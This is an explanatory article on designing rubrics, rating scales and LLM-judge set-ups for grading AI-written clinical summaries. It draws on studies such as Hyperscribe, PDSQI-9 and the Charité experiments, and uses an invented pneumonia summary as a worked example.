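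*LiveMedBench* also offers some evidence that grading separate items works better than giving one overall grade. On 50 cases, item-by-item grading by GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, against 0.26 for a judge that gave an overall score. With so few cases, the plausible ranges for the two correlations overlap (roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and -0.02 to 0.50). The comparison also favours the item-by-item grader, because the physicians scored the answers using the same criteria as it did.

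### The study of 823 encounters

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of case-specific rubrics on clinical notes. The study evaluated Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work and employs or contracts four of the researchers. The study used 823 cases, 736 from real encounters with 168 patients and 87 synthetic. Most were short stretches of a consultation, and the median length was 419 words.

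Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes produced by different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. They then each wrote weighted criteria, typically five, each beginning "Reward for". Every rubric had to include one criterion on overall completeness and one on not repeating information already in the chart.

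A language model then scored the best and worst notes three times each against the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst note. This is a good way to check that written criteria capture what their author had in mind. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and the study used 1,646. The median gap of 83 points between the best and worst notes is less impressive because the researchers had already discarded every rubric that failed to separate them.

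OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, also wrote one rubric for each case from the same transcript and history. Each of these rubrics had four to six criteria and did not have to pass the best-and-worst test.

The researchers ran seven experiments, each with a different version of Hyperscribe. Each version produced ten notes per case, and the scoring model graded all ten against both clinicians' rubrics and o3's. Each rubric therefore gave a ranking of the ten notes. The researchers compared these rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of note pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from -1 to 1. With no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on three pairs out of four.

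| Version of Hyperscribe | Median note score | Tau, two clinicians' rubrics | Tau, clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
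| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four experiments, clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other than with the model's, with median taus of 0.47 to 0.57 against 0.34 to 0.44. In the last three, the medians were 0.38 to 0.43 for clinician pairs and 0.42 to 0.46 for clinician-model pairs. The same scoring model produced every ranking of the ten notes, and no clinician ranked them, so tau measures how much the rankings depended on whose rubric the scoring model applied.

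Agreement between the clinicians' rubrics may have fallen partly because the scores were compressed near the top of the scale. Once Hyperscribe moved to newer language models, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. Ten notes that all score between 95% and 100% are hard to rank, because ties and trivial differences decide much of the order.

It doesn't explain why agreement with the model's rubrics held up or rose slightly. The model wrote one rubric per case, and the researchers used the same one in all seven experiments, changing only the notes. The rubrics therefore could not have improved, although Shah, Hines and colleagues give that as the reason.

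A likelier reason is that the clinicians wrote their criteria after looking at several drafts, and a rubric passed only if it separated a good draft from a bad one. Two clinicians looking at drafts of the same case would tend to write criteria about the same visible faults. The model wasn't given the drafts. If later versions of Hyperscribe stopped making those faults, the clinicians' rubrics would lose what they had in common, while criteria about general completeness would work as before. The published figures can't confirm this, but it would help to compare agreement before and after the switch to newer models, on cases with similarly spread scores.

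The crossover is also small. The model's advantage was 0.07 in the fifth experiment, 0.03 in the sixth and zero in the seventh. It would be more useful to check how often the model-written rubrics score the clinician's preferred note above the rejected one. Without that check, the study supports using model-written rubrics to rank versions of a product, but not to replace clinicians' decisions about what a note must contain.

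### The pneumonia summary under both rubrics

The invented draft from the first section omits a penicillin allergy and wrongly says that the patient continued warfarin. Under PDSQI-9 it would score 2 for "accurate" because it has one major falsification. It would also score 2 for "thorough" because it omits the allergy, which is pertinent, and potentially pertinent details such as the name of the antibiotic and the kidney results. It has no citations, so it gets 1 for "cited". It mentions the kidneys and warfarin without considering whether the team needs to rethink the drug, so 3 is fair for "synthesized". A grader might give 4 for "useful" and 5 each for "organized", "comprehensible" and "succinct". The language is not stigmatizing.

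The eight numerical scores average 3.4. Correcting the warfarin sentence and adding the allergy raises "accurate" to 5 and "thorough" to 4, but raises the average only to 4.0. Averaging the two low scores with marks for tidy prose nearly hides the problems they indicate.

A clinician's case-specific rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Credit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the penicillin allergy | 5 | 0 | 0 |
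| States that the team stopped warfarin on day two | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that kidney function worsened | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reports pneumonia and the response to antibiotics | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Covers the important content overall | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Avoids repetition | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The draft earns 9 of 20 points (45%), and the corrected version earns 19 (95%). The clinician has already decided that the allergy matters, so the grader doesn't have to work that out.

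The corrected summary might also mention a cardiology appointment that nobody arranged, the kind of fabrication that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-4's emergency summaries. The case-specific rubric has no criterion for appointments, so the score would stay at 95%. Under PDSQI-9, a grader who checks the record would lower the "accurate" rating from 5 to 2.

The table's second weakness is that it penalizes a false statement no more than an omission. A draft that never mentions warfarin would score 45%, the same as the original draft, which falsely says the patient continued it, although the false statement is more dangerous. Rubrics on the Hyperscribe pattern share this weakness because all their weights are positive. Deducting 5 points for the false statement, as *LiveMedBench* would allow, would lower the original draft to 20% and leave the draft that omits warfarin at 45%.

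### Cost, comparability and blind spots

Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A model-written rubric cost about two cents. The clinicians' time was still good value for testing software, because each rubric was used to grade 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions. That is 42 cents of clinician time per note, and the figure falls with each further version tested.

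For a summary of a new patient's record, however, a clinician would spend longer writing a case-specific rubric than the ten minutes or so it takes to grade the summary with PDSQI-9. Clinician-written case-specific rubrics are therefore better suited to a standing set of test cases, with a fixed rubric used for the daily flow of new summaries. Models can quickly write case-specific criteria for new patients, but a model that misses an allergy in the record will also leave it out of the criteria.

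Scores from a fixed rubric are easier to compare across patients, since a 2 for "accurate" is supposed to mean a major falsification in any specialty. A percentage from a case-specific rubric depends on how demanding the rubric's author was. When physicians answered a sample of the *ClinConsensus* cases, other physicians found that their answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A model that also met 10 would score 33%, which looks low but matches the physicians' average. Percentages from case-specific rubrics are best for comparing versions of a product on the same cases.

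Some evidence suggests that case-specific criteria catch dangers that general ones miss. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, graded simulated video consultations with both kinds of rubric. On the general rubric, their AI system came fairly close to primary care physicians for management plans (82% against 90%). On the case-specific rubrics, the gap was wider for spotting warning signs (67% against 87%). In a case of depression, for instance, the system did not screen properly for self-harm.

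Graders also applied the specific criteria more consistently. When pairs of raters who played the same patient ranked the systems and physicians, their rankings agreed with a tau of 0.55 to 0.92 in the case-specific categories. On the general items, tau ranged from 0.86 for taking a family history to -0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns, and was 0.14 for explaining things clearly. These figures come from only ten scenarios, and the two raters in each pair took part in different consultations, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in performance.

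Specific wording doesn't remove all disagreement. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians marked individual criteria as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between criteria and between physicians left 81.8% of the variation in these judgments unexplained. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the individual case, so better wording may not reduce it.

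Someone writing a list of criteria cannot foresee every error. In a companion paper to the Hyperscribe study, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), one user reported a note that was nearly perfect but attributed the psychiatric problems of the patient's father to the patient. Few people would think to write a criterion for that error. The clinicians who wrote the rubrics also found treatment plans hard to put into criteria, and one said the results "tended to be very generic".

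A hospital with a standing set of test cases can combine case-specific and general items in one rubric. It can list the facts that each summary must contain and add one general item for which the grader checks every statement against the source record.

### Rules for drafting

An attribute should be named after the quality that a good score indicates. Eight of the PDSQI-9 attributes are, but "Stigmatizing" is not. Its definition describes a summary free of stigmatizing language, but the judge is asked whether such language is present, so "yes" is the bad answer. A judge could easily return the wrong value, and an analyst could add the score to the total with the wrong sign. Naming the attribute "Free of stigmatizing language" would avoid both mistakes. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) presents a yes/no checklist for AI-written notes in which "yes" must always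 be the good answer. A model rewrites any question that breaks this rule.

Each item should cover one thing that the grader can verify. The item "Handles medication and allergies appropriately" leaves a grader unsure how to score a summary that reports the warfarin correctly but omits the allergy. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues required every item to be observable in the recording, important enough that missing it could change the patient's care, and compatible with different clinical styles. A summary should meet an item about stopping warfarin whether it says "anticoagulation ceased on day two" or "the team stopped warfarin".

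Items should not overlap by accident. In the pneumonia rubric, a summary that omits the allergy loses points twice, once on the allergy item and again under overall completeness. The rubric's author may want this, but then the weights should account for the double deduction.

Where a false statement would be worse than an omission, the rubric needs to penalize it more, either by deducting points or by including a separate item such as "says nothing that contradicts the decision to stop warfarin". The rubric also needs to keep averaging from hiding the most dangerous errors. With the weights above, and half credit for overall completeness, a summary that omits the allergy but gets the warfarin right still scores 70%. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues marked critical safety steps as "non-negotiable", and a hospital could go further and hold back any summary that fails such an item, whatever its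 total score.

A rubric that uses a vague word such as "useful" needs to specify the summary's intended reader, because a cardiologist, an emergency doctor and the patient's family physician will want different details.

Finally, the author should test each item on a summary that deliberately breaks it. Zhou and colleagues took ten good notes that satisfied a checklist question, had a model rewrite each one to violate it, and discarded the question if the judge answered "no" for fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes. Scores on their final 25 questions, drawn from clinicians' feedback on some 22,000 encounters, also changed when sentences were repeated or text was scrambled. Neither change significantly affected scores on a ten-question checklist that a model had written without the feedback. For the pneumonia case, the author can run this test in a minute by deleting the allergy from a good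 summary, running the judge again and checking whether the allergy item changes from "yes" to "no".

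## Rating scales and score descriptions

After deciding what a rubric should cover, its author has to decide which scores a grader can give. A pass/fail item suits a hospital deciding whether to release a summary, but it can't show that one acceptable summary is better than another. A three-level item adds a middle category, such as "only minor facts missing". A five-point item can separate one serious omission from several. For a scale from 0 to 10, it is hard to write eleven descriptions that graders can tell apart.

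Coarse scales such as pass/fail lose less information than they seem to when a hospital compares products over many summaries. If 90 of 100 summaries from one product pass and 80 of 100 from another do, the pass rates show a difference that a single grade could not. Scales with more values help most when nearly every summary passes, but only if graders use the extra values.

### Scores that bunch together

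Graders often leave much of a scale unused. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, physicians used the PDSQI-9 to grade summaries, including some that models had been prompted to write badly. The median score was still 5 out of 5 for both "accurate" and "comprehensible", and no summary got a 1 for "comprehensible". When almost every score is a 4 or a 5, small differences in taste make up much of the variation. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between graders, was only 0.15 for "comprehensible", compared with 0.77 for "cited", where the middle half of the scores ran from 1 to 5.

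Model judges bunch their scores too. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers from 0 to 5, and the model gave 78.9% of them the top score. Many of those scores may have been deserved, because the model was grading its own answers to questions it usually gets right. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found bunching that is harder to justify, because judges scored pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. On a 1-to-10 scale, preferred answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8, but rejected answers scored only slightly lower. On a 1-to-5 scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the preferred answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and ties were frequent.

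How scores cluster depends on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen models gave mathematical solutions scores close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open models used most of the scale on the same solutions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 law essays on a scale with half-point steps. It gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect a fail or a pass, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses.

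Other LLM judges avoid extreme scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this tendency on clinical scales, where the extreme scores often matter most for screening. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models graded school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some narrowing would appear even with an unbiased judge, because the essays with the most extreme human scores include some that humans misjudged. The models' average scores also ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, so a cut-off chosen for one model may be badly wrong for another.

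When a judge's scores bunch at the top of the scale, it is hard to tell whether a new version of a product is better. Bunching in the middle is more dangerous in a hospital, because a summary that deserves a 1 may get a 3 and pass. Counting how often the judge gives each score takes a few minutes and reveals both problems.

### Does a longer scale help?

A few recent experiments changed only the scale and kept the material and the judge the same. None used clinical summaries. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the experiment tested the range of numbers and not the number of available scores. They then compared the average human score with the average model score:

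| Scale | ICC, all 150 items | ICC, 25 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0–10 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| 0–100 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the evidence is thin. If agreement rose or fell steadily with the length of the scale, 0–10 would have ranked between the other two. Instead, it came last on one of the six test sets and first on another, which covered open-ended conversation. Each set had only 25 items, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Changing the judge had a larger effect. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human average was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B.

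Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models on more than 500 sentences for each of two qualities, sentiment and toxicity. Scores on fine scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) were slightly closer to human ratings than scores on scales of seven whole numbers, with average errors per sentence of 0.44 and 0.55 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Rounding may account for much of this gap. The human reference was the average of 10 or 15 people's ratings, which is rarely a whole number, so even a perfect judge restricted to whole numbers would miss it by about a quarter of a point.

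The scale from -3 to 3 in that experiment is best avoided because judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. This was probably because zero suggests "neutral", while a harmless sentence belongs at the bottom of the scale. Among the remaining scales, the choice shifted average toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points. Completeness has no neutral midpoint either, so a clinical rubric doesn't need negative scores for it.

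Scores also don't convert reliably from one scale to another. Kim and colleagues converted all their scores to percentages and found that GPT-5-mini's average for open-ended chat answers was 97.4% on the 0–5 scale but 93.3% on the 0–100 scale. For answers to prompts with explicit formatting and content instructions, 24% of individual scores differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two scales. Rounding to the nearest whole point out of five can't explain these differences, because it changes a score by at most 10 percentage points, but ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them. A hospital that holds back summaries scoring below 3 out of 5 can't assume that 60 out of 100 is an equivalent cut-off.

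### Describing what earns each score

The descriptions of the scores seem to matter more than the number of points on the scale. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on general tasks and concluded that judges need both score descriptions and reference answers to agree well with humans. Asking the judge to reason step by step added little when the criteria were detailed.

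Even one anchor can make a model's scores more consistent across scales. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score chat answers on deliberately awkward ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48. These scores differed from its 0–5 scores by more than 10 percentage points in 29% of cases. The share fell to 14% when they told the model that a fully correct or excellent answer earns the maximum. A hospital would not choose such a range, but the experiment shows that a model may not use the top of an unfamiliar scale as intended.

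More detailed instructions can also change which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. In a separate pass/fail task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges compare answers to hard questions with the correct answers. Average accuracy was about 96.5% and depended little on how detailed the prompt was. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the mistakes were wrong answers that the judge passed, compared with 52% with a long prompt containing detailed rules and examples. For a hospital trying to stop unsafe summaries, that is an improvement, though more sound summaries would be held back.

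Score descriptions for completeness depend on which facts count as important, and models disagree about this when they have no written rubric. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade the importance of details that a clinical note might omit or get wrong. Without a rubric, two models had a kappa of 0.177. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical. With a written rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662.

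The rubric has three grades, and the grader asks these questions in order:

1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

Each grade also comes with examples, and a grader torn between two grades takes the lower one.

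The rise in kappa from 0.177 to 0.662 overstates the rubric's effect, because the models and the details also changed. The first kappa is for two successive versions from one model family grading 171 details, and the second is for two models from different families grading 683. When Fox and colleagues applied the rubric to the original, harder comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is probably a fairer measure of the improvement. The rubric also made models grade more severely. One family graded 64% of 472 details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it.

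Consistent grades could still be wrong, so an independent clinician applied the same rubric to 12 findings from a companion study. Nine grades matched, and the other three differed by one grade. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and Fox and colleagues sell evaluation software.

### Anchors for completeness

The PDSQI-9 anchors for "thorough" treat all pertinent omissions alike, and no score fits a summary with exactly one pertinent omission and one potentially pertinent one. The following anchors use the distinction between critical and supporting facts and reserve the two lowest scores for summaries that leave out something critical:

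| Score | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 5 | No critical or supporting fact is missing |
| 4 | No critical fact is missing, but one or two supporting facts are |
| 3 | No critical fact is missing, but three or more supporting facts are |
| 2 | One critical fact is missing |
| 1 | Two or more critical facts are missing |

If a summary gets a fact wrong, the grader deducts for accuracy only, so the same error isn't penalized twice. A grader who can't decide whether a fact is critical treats it as critical. Fox and colleagues chose the opposite rule to avoid exaggerating severity in their research, but for a hospital checking summaries before release, missing a dangerous omission is worse than exaggerating the severity of a minor one.

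Besides the penicillin allergy, the invented pneumonia summary leaves out two supporting facts, the name of the antibiotic and the kidney results. The table below gives completeness scores on four scales for this summary and two edited versions. One version only deletes the false warfarin sentence. The other adds the allergy and correctly says that the team stopped warfarin on day two. On the pass/fail scale, a summary passes if no critical fact is missing. On the three-level scale, 0 means a critical fact is missing, 1 means only supporting facts are missing, and 2 means nothing is missing.

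| Scale | Original draft | Warfarin sentence deleted | Both errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Three levels (0–2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Five points, with anchors | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0–10, no anchors | Perhaps 4 to 6 | Perhaps 3 to 5 | Perhaps 7 to 9 |

Only the anchored five-point scale reliably separates all three versions. The 0–10 scale has more than enough values, but it has no anchors, so one grader might give the original draft a 4 while another gives the version with two critical omissions a 5. Pass/fail is cruder but is enough to reject both unsafe versions.

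Deleting the false sentence about warfarin raises accuracy but lowers completeness from 2 to 1, because the summary no longer mentions the drug, so the two scores need to be read together. Score descriptions also can't help if the judge fails to detect that the allergy is missing. Fox and colleagues found that changing the wording or the answer format did not by itself make judges useful for detecting omissions.

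### The Charité study

Stadler and colleagues, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested how well models apply a rubric with short scales. They used 122 summary statements that medical students wrote in English or German about six virtual patients. Two of the rubric's six items have two levels and cover whether the statement is factually accurate and whether it identifies the patient. The other four have three levels and cover qualifying terms, the translation of findings into broader medical concepts, the narrowing of the diagnosis, and overall quality.

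Four models scored every statement: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the much smaller Mistral 7B. Every prompt contained the rubric and the patient's case. Zero-shot prompts had no graded examples, while few-shot prompts had three. Each type also had a chain-of-thought version, which added the phrase "Let's think step by step", meant to make the model reason in steps before answering. The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt also gave the reasons behind the example scores. Five runs of each combination of model and prompt produced 58,560 scores.

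The ranges in the table cover all four prompting methods. The ICC and Fleiss' kappa measure agreement among a model's five runs, while the last three columns compare its scores with those two experts had agreed on. The table gives the average of AC1, which applies to the two-level items, and AC2, which applies to the three-level items.

| Model | ICC across runs | Fleiss' kappa across runs | AC1/AC2, zero-shot | AC1/AC2, few-shot with reasons | Exact match, few-shot with reasons |
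|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.92–0.98 | 0.66–0.91 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.92–0.99 | 0.59–0.94 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88–0.92 | 0.32–0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% |

The ICCs are high for every model, but they describe the average of five runs. Mistral 7B's lowest ICC, 0.88, is equivalent to about 0.59 for a single run, and its kappas show that its exact score often changed between runs. It was also the only model to give impossible scores, such as a 3 on an item with a maximum of 2, though it did so only eight times.

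A model can give the same scores on every run and still be wrong. With a zero-shot prompt, Claude's scores were identical across runs but matched the experts' only 59% of the time, so taking the majority of several runs would have changed nothing. Mistral Large's scores were less repeatable but agreed more closely with the experts', so a hospital can't choose a judge by repeatability alone.

Few-shot prompts with reasons gave every model its best average agreement. Examples without reasons were less dependable and lowered Mistral Large's average from 0.82 to 0.73. Its agreement on factual accuracy was 0.53 with these examples, and adding reasons raised that agreement to 0.85. Without reasons, three example scores may not show a model which feature of the statement earned them.

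The phrase "Let's think step by step" made almost no difference on its own. GPT-4o and Mistral Large had the same averages with and without it, and Claude went from 0.63 to 0.64. The final prompts told all the models to return only the scores, so they could not write out any steps. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a judge. The gain in the few-shot condition probably came from the experts' reasons in the prompt.

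Agreement was generally higher on the two-level items. The best results were 0.985 for identifying the patient and 0.88 for factual accuracy, while the best results on the three-level items ranged from 0.81 for translating findings into broader concepts to 0.92 for overall quality. These results do not show that two levels are better than three, because the items measure different things. Checking whether a statement identifies the patient is easier than judging how well it interprets the findings. To isolate the effect of the scale, researchers would have to score the same item on both scales.

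Skewed ratings may also account for part of the difference. Most of the students' statements were factually accurate, and AC1 tends to be high when nearly everything passes. If 105 of the 122 statements were accurate, a model that passed every statement regardless of content would get an AC1 of 0.84. Mistral 7B also got 0.84 for factual accuracy with zero-shot prompts, with no reported variation between runs, even though it was erratic on other items. A high AC1 on such a skewed item can't rule out that the model passed every statement, though the matching figures don't prove that it did.

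The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. The material they graded is a more lasting limitation, because a model that can grade a student's one-to-three-sentence statement against a short case may still do poorly at grading a hospital summary against years of notes.

### Combining the scores

A hospital usually wants one decision per summary, which means combining several scores. The simplest method is to average them. Here are the invented draft and two other summaries, scored from 1 to 5:

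| Summary | Relevance | Completeness | Coherence | Accuracy | Average | Lowest score | Critical failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented draft | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 | 2 | Yes |
| Clumsy but safe | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | No |
| Correct but badly ordered | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.25 | 2 | No |

The invented draft has the same average as the clumsy but safe summary. If the hospital releases everything with an average of at least 3, it releases both.

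An average lets high scores make up for low ones, whatever the weights. Giving completeness and accuracy double weight lowers the draft's average to 2.83, so the hospital now holds it back. But if someone adds the allergy and leaves the warfarin error, completeness rises to 4, the weighted average rises to 3.5, and the hospital releases a summary that could still lead to a serious mistake.

A minimum-score rule, which requires at least 3 on every attribute, stops the draft with invented content and releases the clumsy summary. It also stops the badly ordered summary, which is inconvenient to read but contains everything the next doctor needs. The rule becomes stricter with every attribute added. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound attributes, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail 19% of sound summaries with four attributes and 37% with nine. Real mistakes tend to occur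 together, so the actual rates would probably be lower, but still well above 5%.

A critical-failure rule holds back a summary only for specified dangers, such as a missing critical fact or a major false statement. In the table, it stops the invented draft and releases the other two. Because it depends on fewer checks, it raises fewer false alarms than a minimum-score rule applied to every attribute. But a summary can avoid every listed danger and still be too confusing to use. A hospital can catch such summaries by applying the critical-failure rule first and then requiring a minimum average from the rest.

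Averages across many summaries can mislead in the same way. Suppose one version of a product scores 4 for completeness on every summary, while another scores 5 on three quarters of them and 1 on the rest. Both average 4.0, but under the anchors above, a quarter of the second version's summaries leave out at least two critical facts. A hospital comparing the two needs the share of summaries scoring 1 or 2 as well as the average.

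## Setting up the judge: the PDSQI-9 experiments

Once a hospital has a rubric, it has to choose a model and decide whether to show the model graded examples, whether to train it and how many times to run it. Croxford and colleagues compared these choices on one set of summaries, using physicians' PDSQI-9 scores as the standard. Their study appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in *npj Digital Medicine* later that year. Some of the team worked at Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals.

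The best-known result is the ICC of 0.818 between the physicians and a judge that used OpenAI's o3-mini. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites this figure as evidence of strong agreement. It is weaker evidence than it looks, but the comparisons behind it are useful to anyone building a judge.

### From notes to scores

The judge received the same material as the physicians: the patient's notes, the summary, and the specialty of the doctor who would read it. It needed the specialty because PDSQI-9 includes a rating of whether the content suits the intended reader. The prompt also contained instructions and the full rubric. Each attribute had a tag with its name, and capital letters distinguished its description from its score definitions.

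The judge had to return its scores as JSON, which pairs each attribute's name with a number so that other software can read the scores. For the invented pneumonia summary, a good judge would return 2 for "accurate", 2 for "thorough", 5 for "organized" and so on. The models followed the format better when the instructions told them to check their formatting before answering.

Epic's *Evaluation-Instruments*, a software package that includes the PDSQI-9 judge, takes the same three inputs. Epic advises users in the documentation to review an instrument before applying it to a different task. Croxford and colleagues advise hospitals to remove attributes they don't need but keep the wording and format of the others unchanged, because the published results apply only to the prompt as tested.

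The researchers divided the 200 summaries from the original PDSQI-9 study into 160 for development and 40 for testing. The development set supplied the graded examples and the training material. In the test set, each patient's notes covered three to five visits and had a median length of about 2,800 words. That is short for a medical record. The paper cites an estimate that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record of about 206,000 words, roughly the length of *Moby-Dick*. Noticing that a summary omits an allergy is harder when the record is more than 70 times as long, and the experiments did not test this.

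Each single-model judge scored every test summary seven times, and the researchers took the median for each attribute. If the seven runs gave the pneumonia summary 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 for "thorough", its score would be 2. The researchers then compared this median with the median of the physicians' scores. Liao and Chen, two members of the team, add in their lecture *AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* that five of the seven physicians had only one to five years of postgraduate experience. The average summary had about four reviews, so some of the physicians' medians come from only a few scores.

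Taking the median of repeated runs helps only if the runs differ. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.01 for GPT-4o and o3-mini. At that setting a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so taking the median makes little difference. They set it to 1.0 for two open models, Mixtral 8×22B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose replies vary more from run to run.

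### Choosing a model and showing it examples

The table lists the main set-ups. The published ICCs describe the average of two ratings, and the next column converts them to single-rating form. Krippendorff's alpha also describes single ratings but, unlike this ICC, falls when a judge is consistently too generous. The last column is the judge's median minus the physicians' median, so a positive number means the judge was more generous.

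| Judge | Set-up | ICC, published | ICC, single rating | Alpha | Median difference (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | No examples | 0.803 | 0.67 | 0.665 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| o3-mini | Five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.677 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No examples | 0.762 | 0.62 | 0.613 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o | No examples | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.574 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o | Five examples | 0.698 | 0.54 | 0.532 | 0 (-1 to 1) |
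| Mixtral 8×22B | No examples | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.429 | 1 (0 to 1) |
| Mixtral 8×22B | Both training stages | 0.746 | 0.59 | 0.459 | 1 (0 to 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No examples | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.151 | 0 (-2 to 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both training stages | 0.560 | 0.39 | 0.350 | 0 (0 to 2) |
| Three o3-mini models | Discussion | 0.768 | 0.62 | 0.623 | 0 (-1 to 1) |

The choice of model mattered more than anything the researchers did to it afterwards. With instructions alone, the published ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.80 across eight models. The two best, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Croxford and colleagues credit reasoning for the two models' lead. That is plausible, but o3-mini and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning also didn't help the smallest model. A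 version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 reached only 0.18, less than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model of the same kind, based on Qwen 2.5 32B, reached 0.72, which makes it a reasonable option for a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own servers.

Few-shot prompting helped little and made some models worse. The researchers drew graded examples at random from the development set, tried one, three and five of them, and kept the number that worked best for each model. Five examples raised o3-mini's ICC by 0.015, which is well within the range of chance, and lowered GPT-4o's from 0.730 to 0.698. A single example lowered Mixtral's ICC by about the same amount as GPT-4o's and made Llama 3.1 8B much worse. Llama's ICC was then 0.004, and it scored a typical attribute three points lower than the physicians did.

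In the Charité study of students' summary statements, examples were most dependable when they included the experts' reasons. Croxford and colleagues did not compare examples with and without reasons, so their results don't rule out a benefit from better examples. Their results show that a hospital has to test examples on its own judge before relying on them. Liao and Chen recommend including both good and bad summaries among the examples, which random selection doesn't guarantee.

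Examples also make the prompt longer and so more expensive. With five examples, the cost per run rose from two cents to five for o3-mini and from three cents to ten for GPT-4o. On this evidence, o3-mini is better value without examples.

### Training a smaller model

Croxford and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×22B in two stages. Training every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so they used QLoRA, which freezes the original model, stores its parameters at lower precision, and trains a small set of added parameters.

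Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the replies it should give. Here each reply was one physician's scores for one summary, so where physicians disagreed, the training data paired the same prompt with different replies. The researchers repeated some reviews so that all seven physicians carried equal weight.

The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model sees a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. For each pair, training increases this margin:

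margin = log(p / p₀) for the preferred reply - log(p / p₀) for the rejected reply

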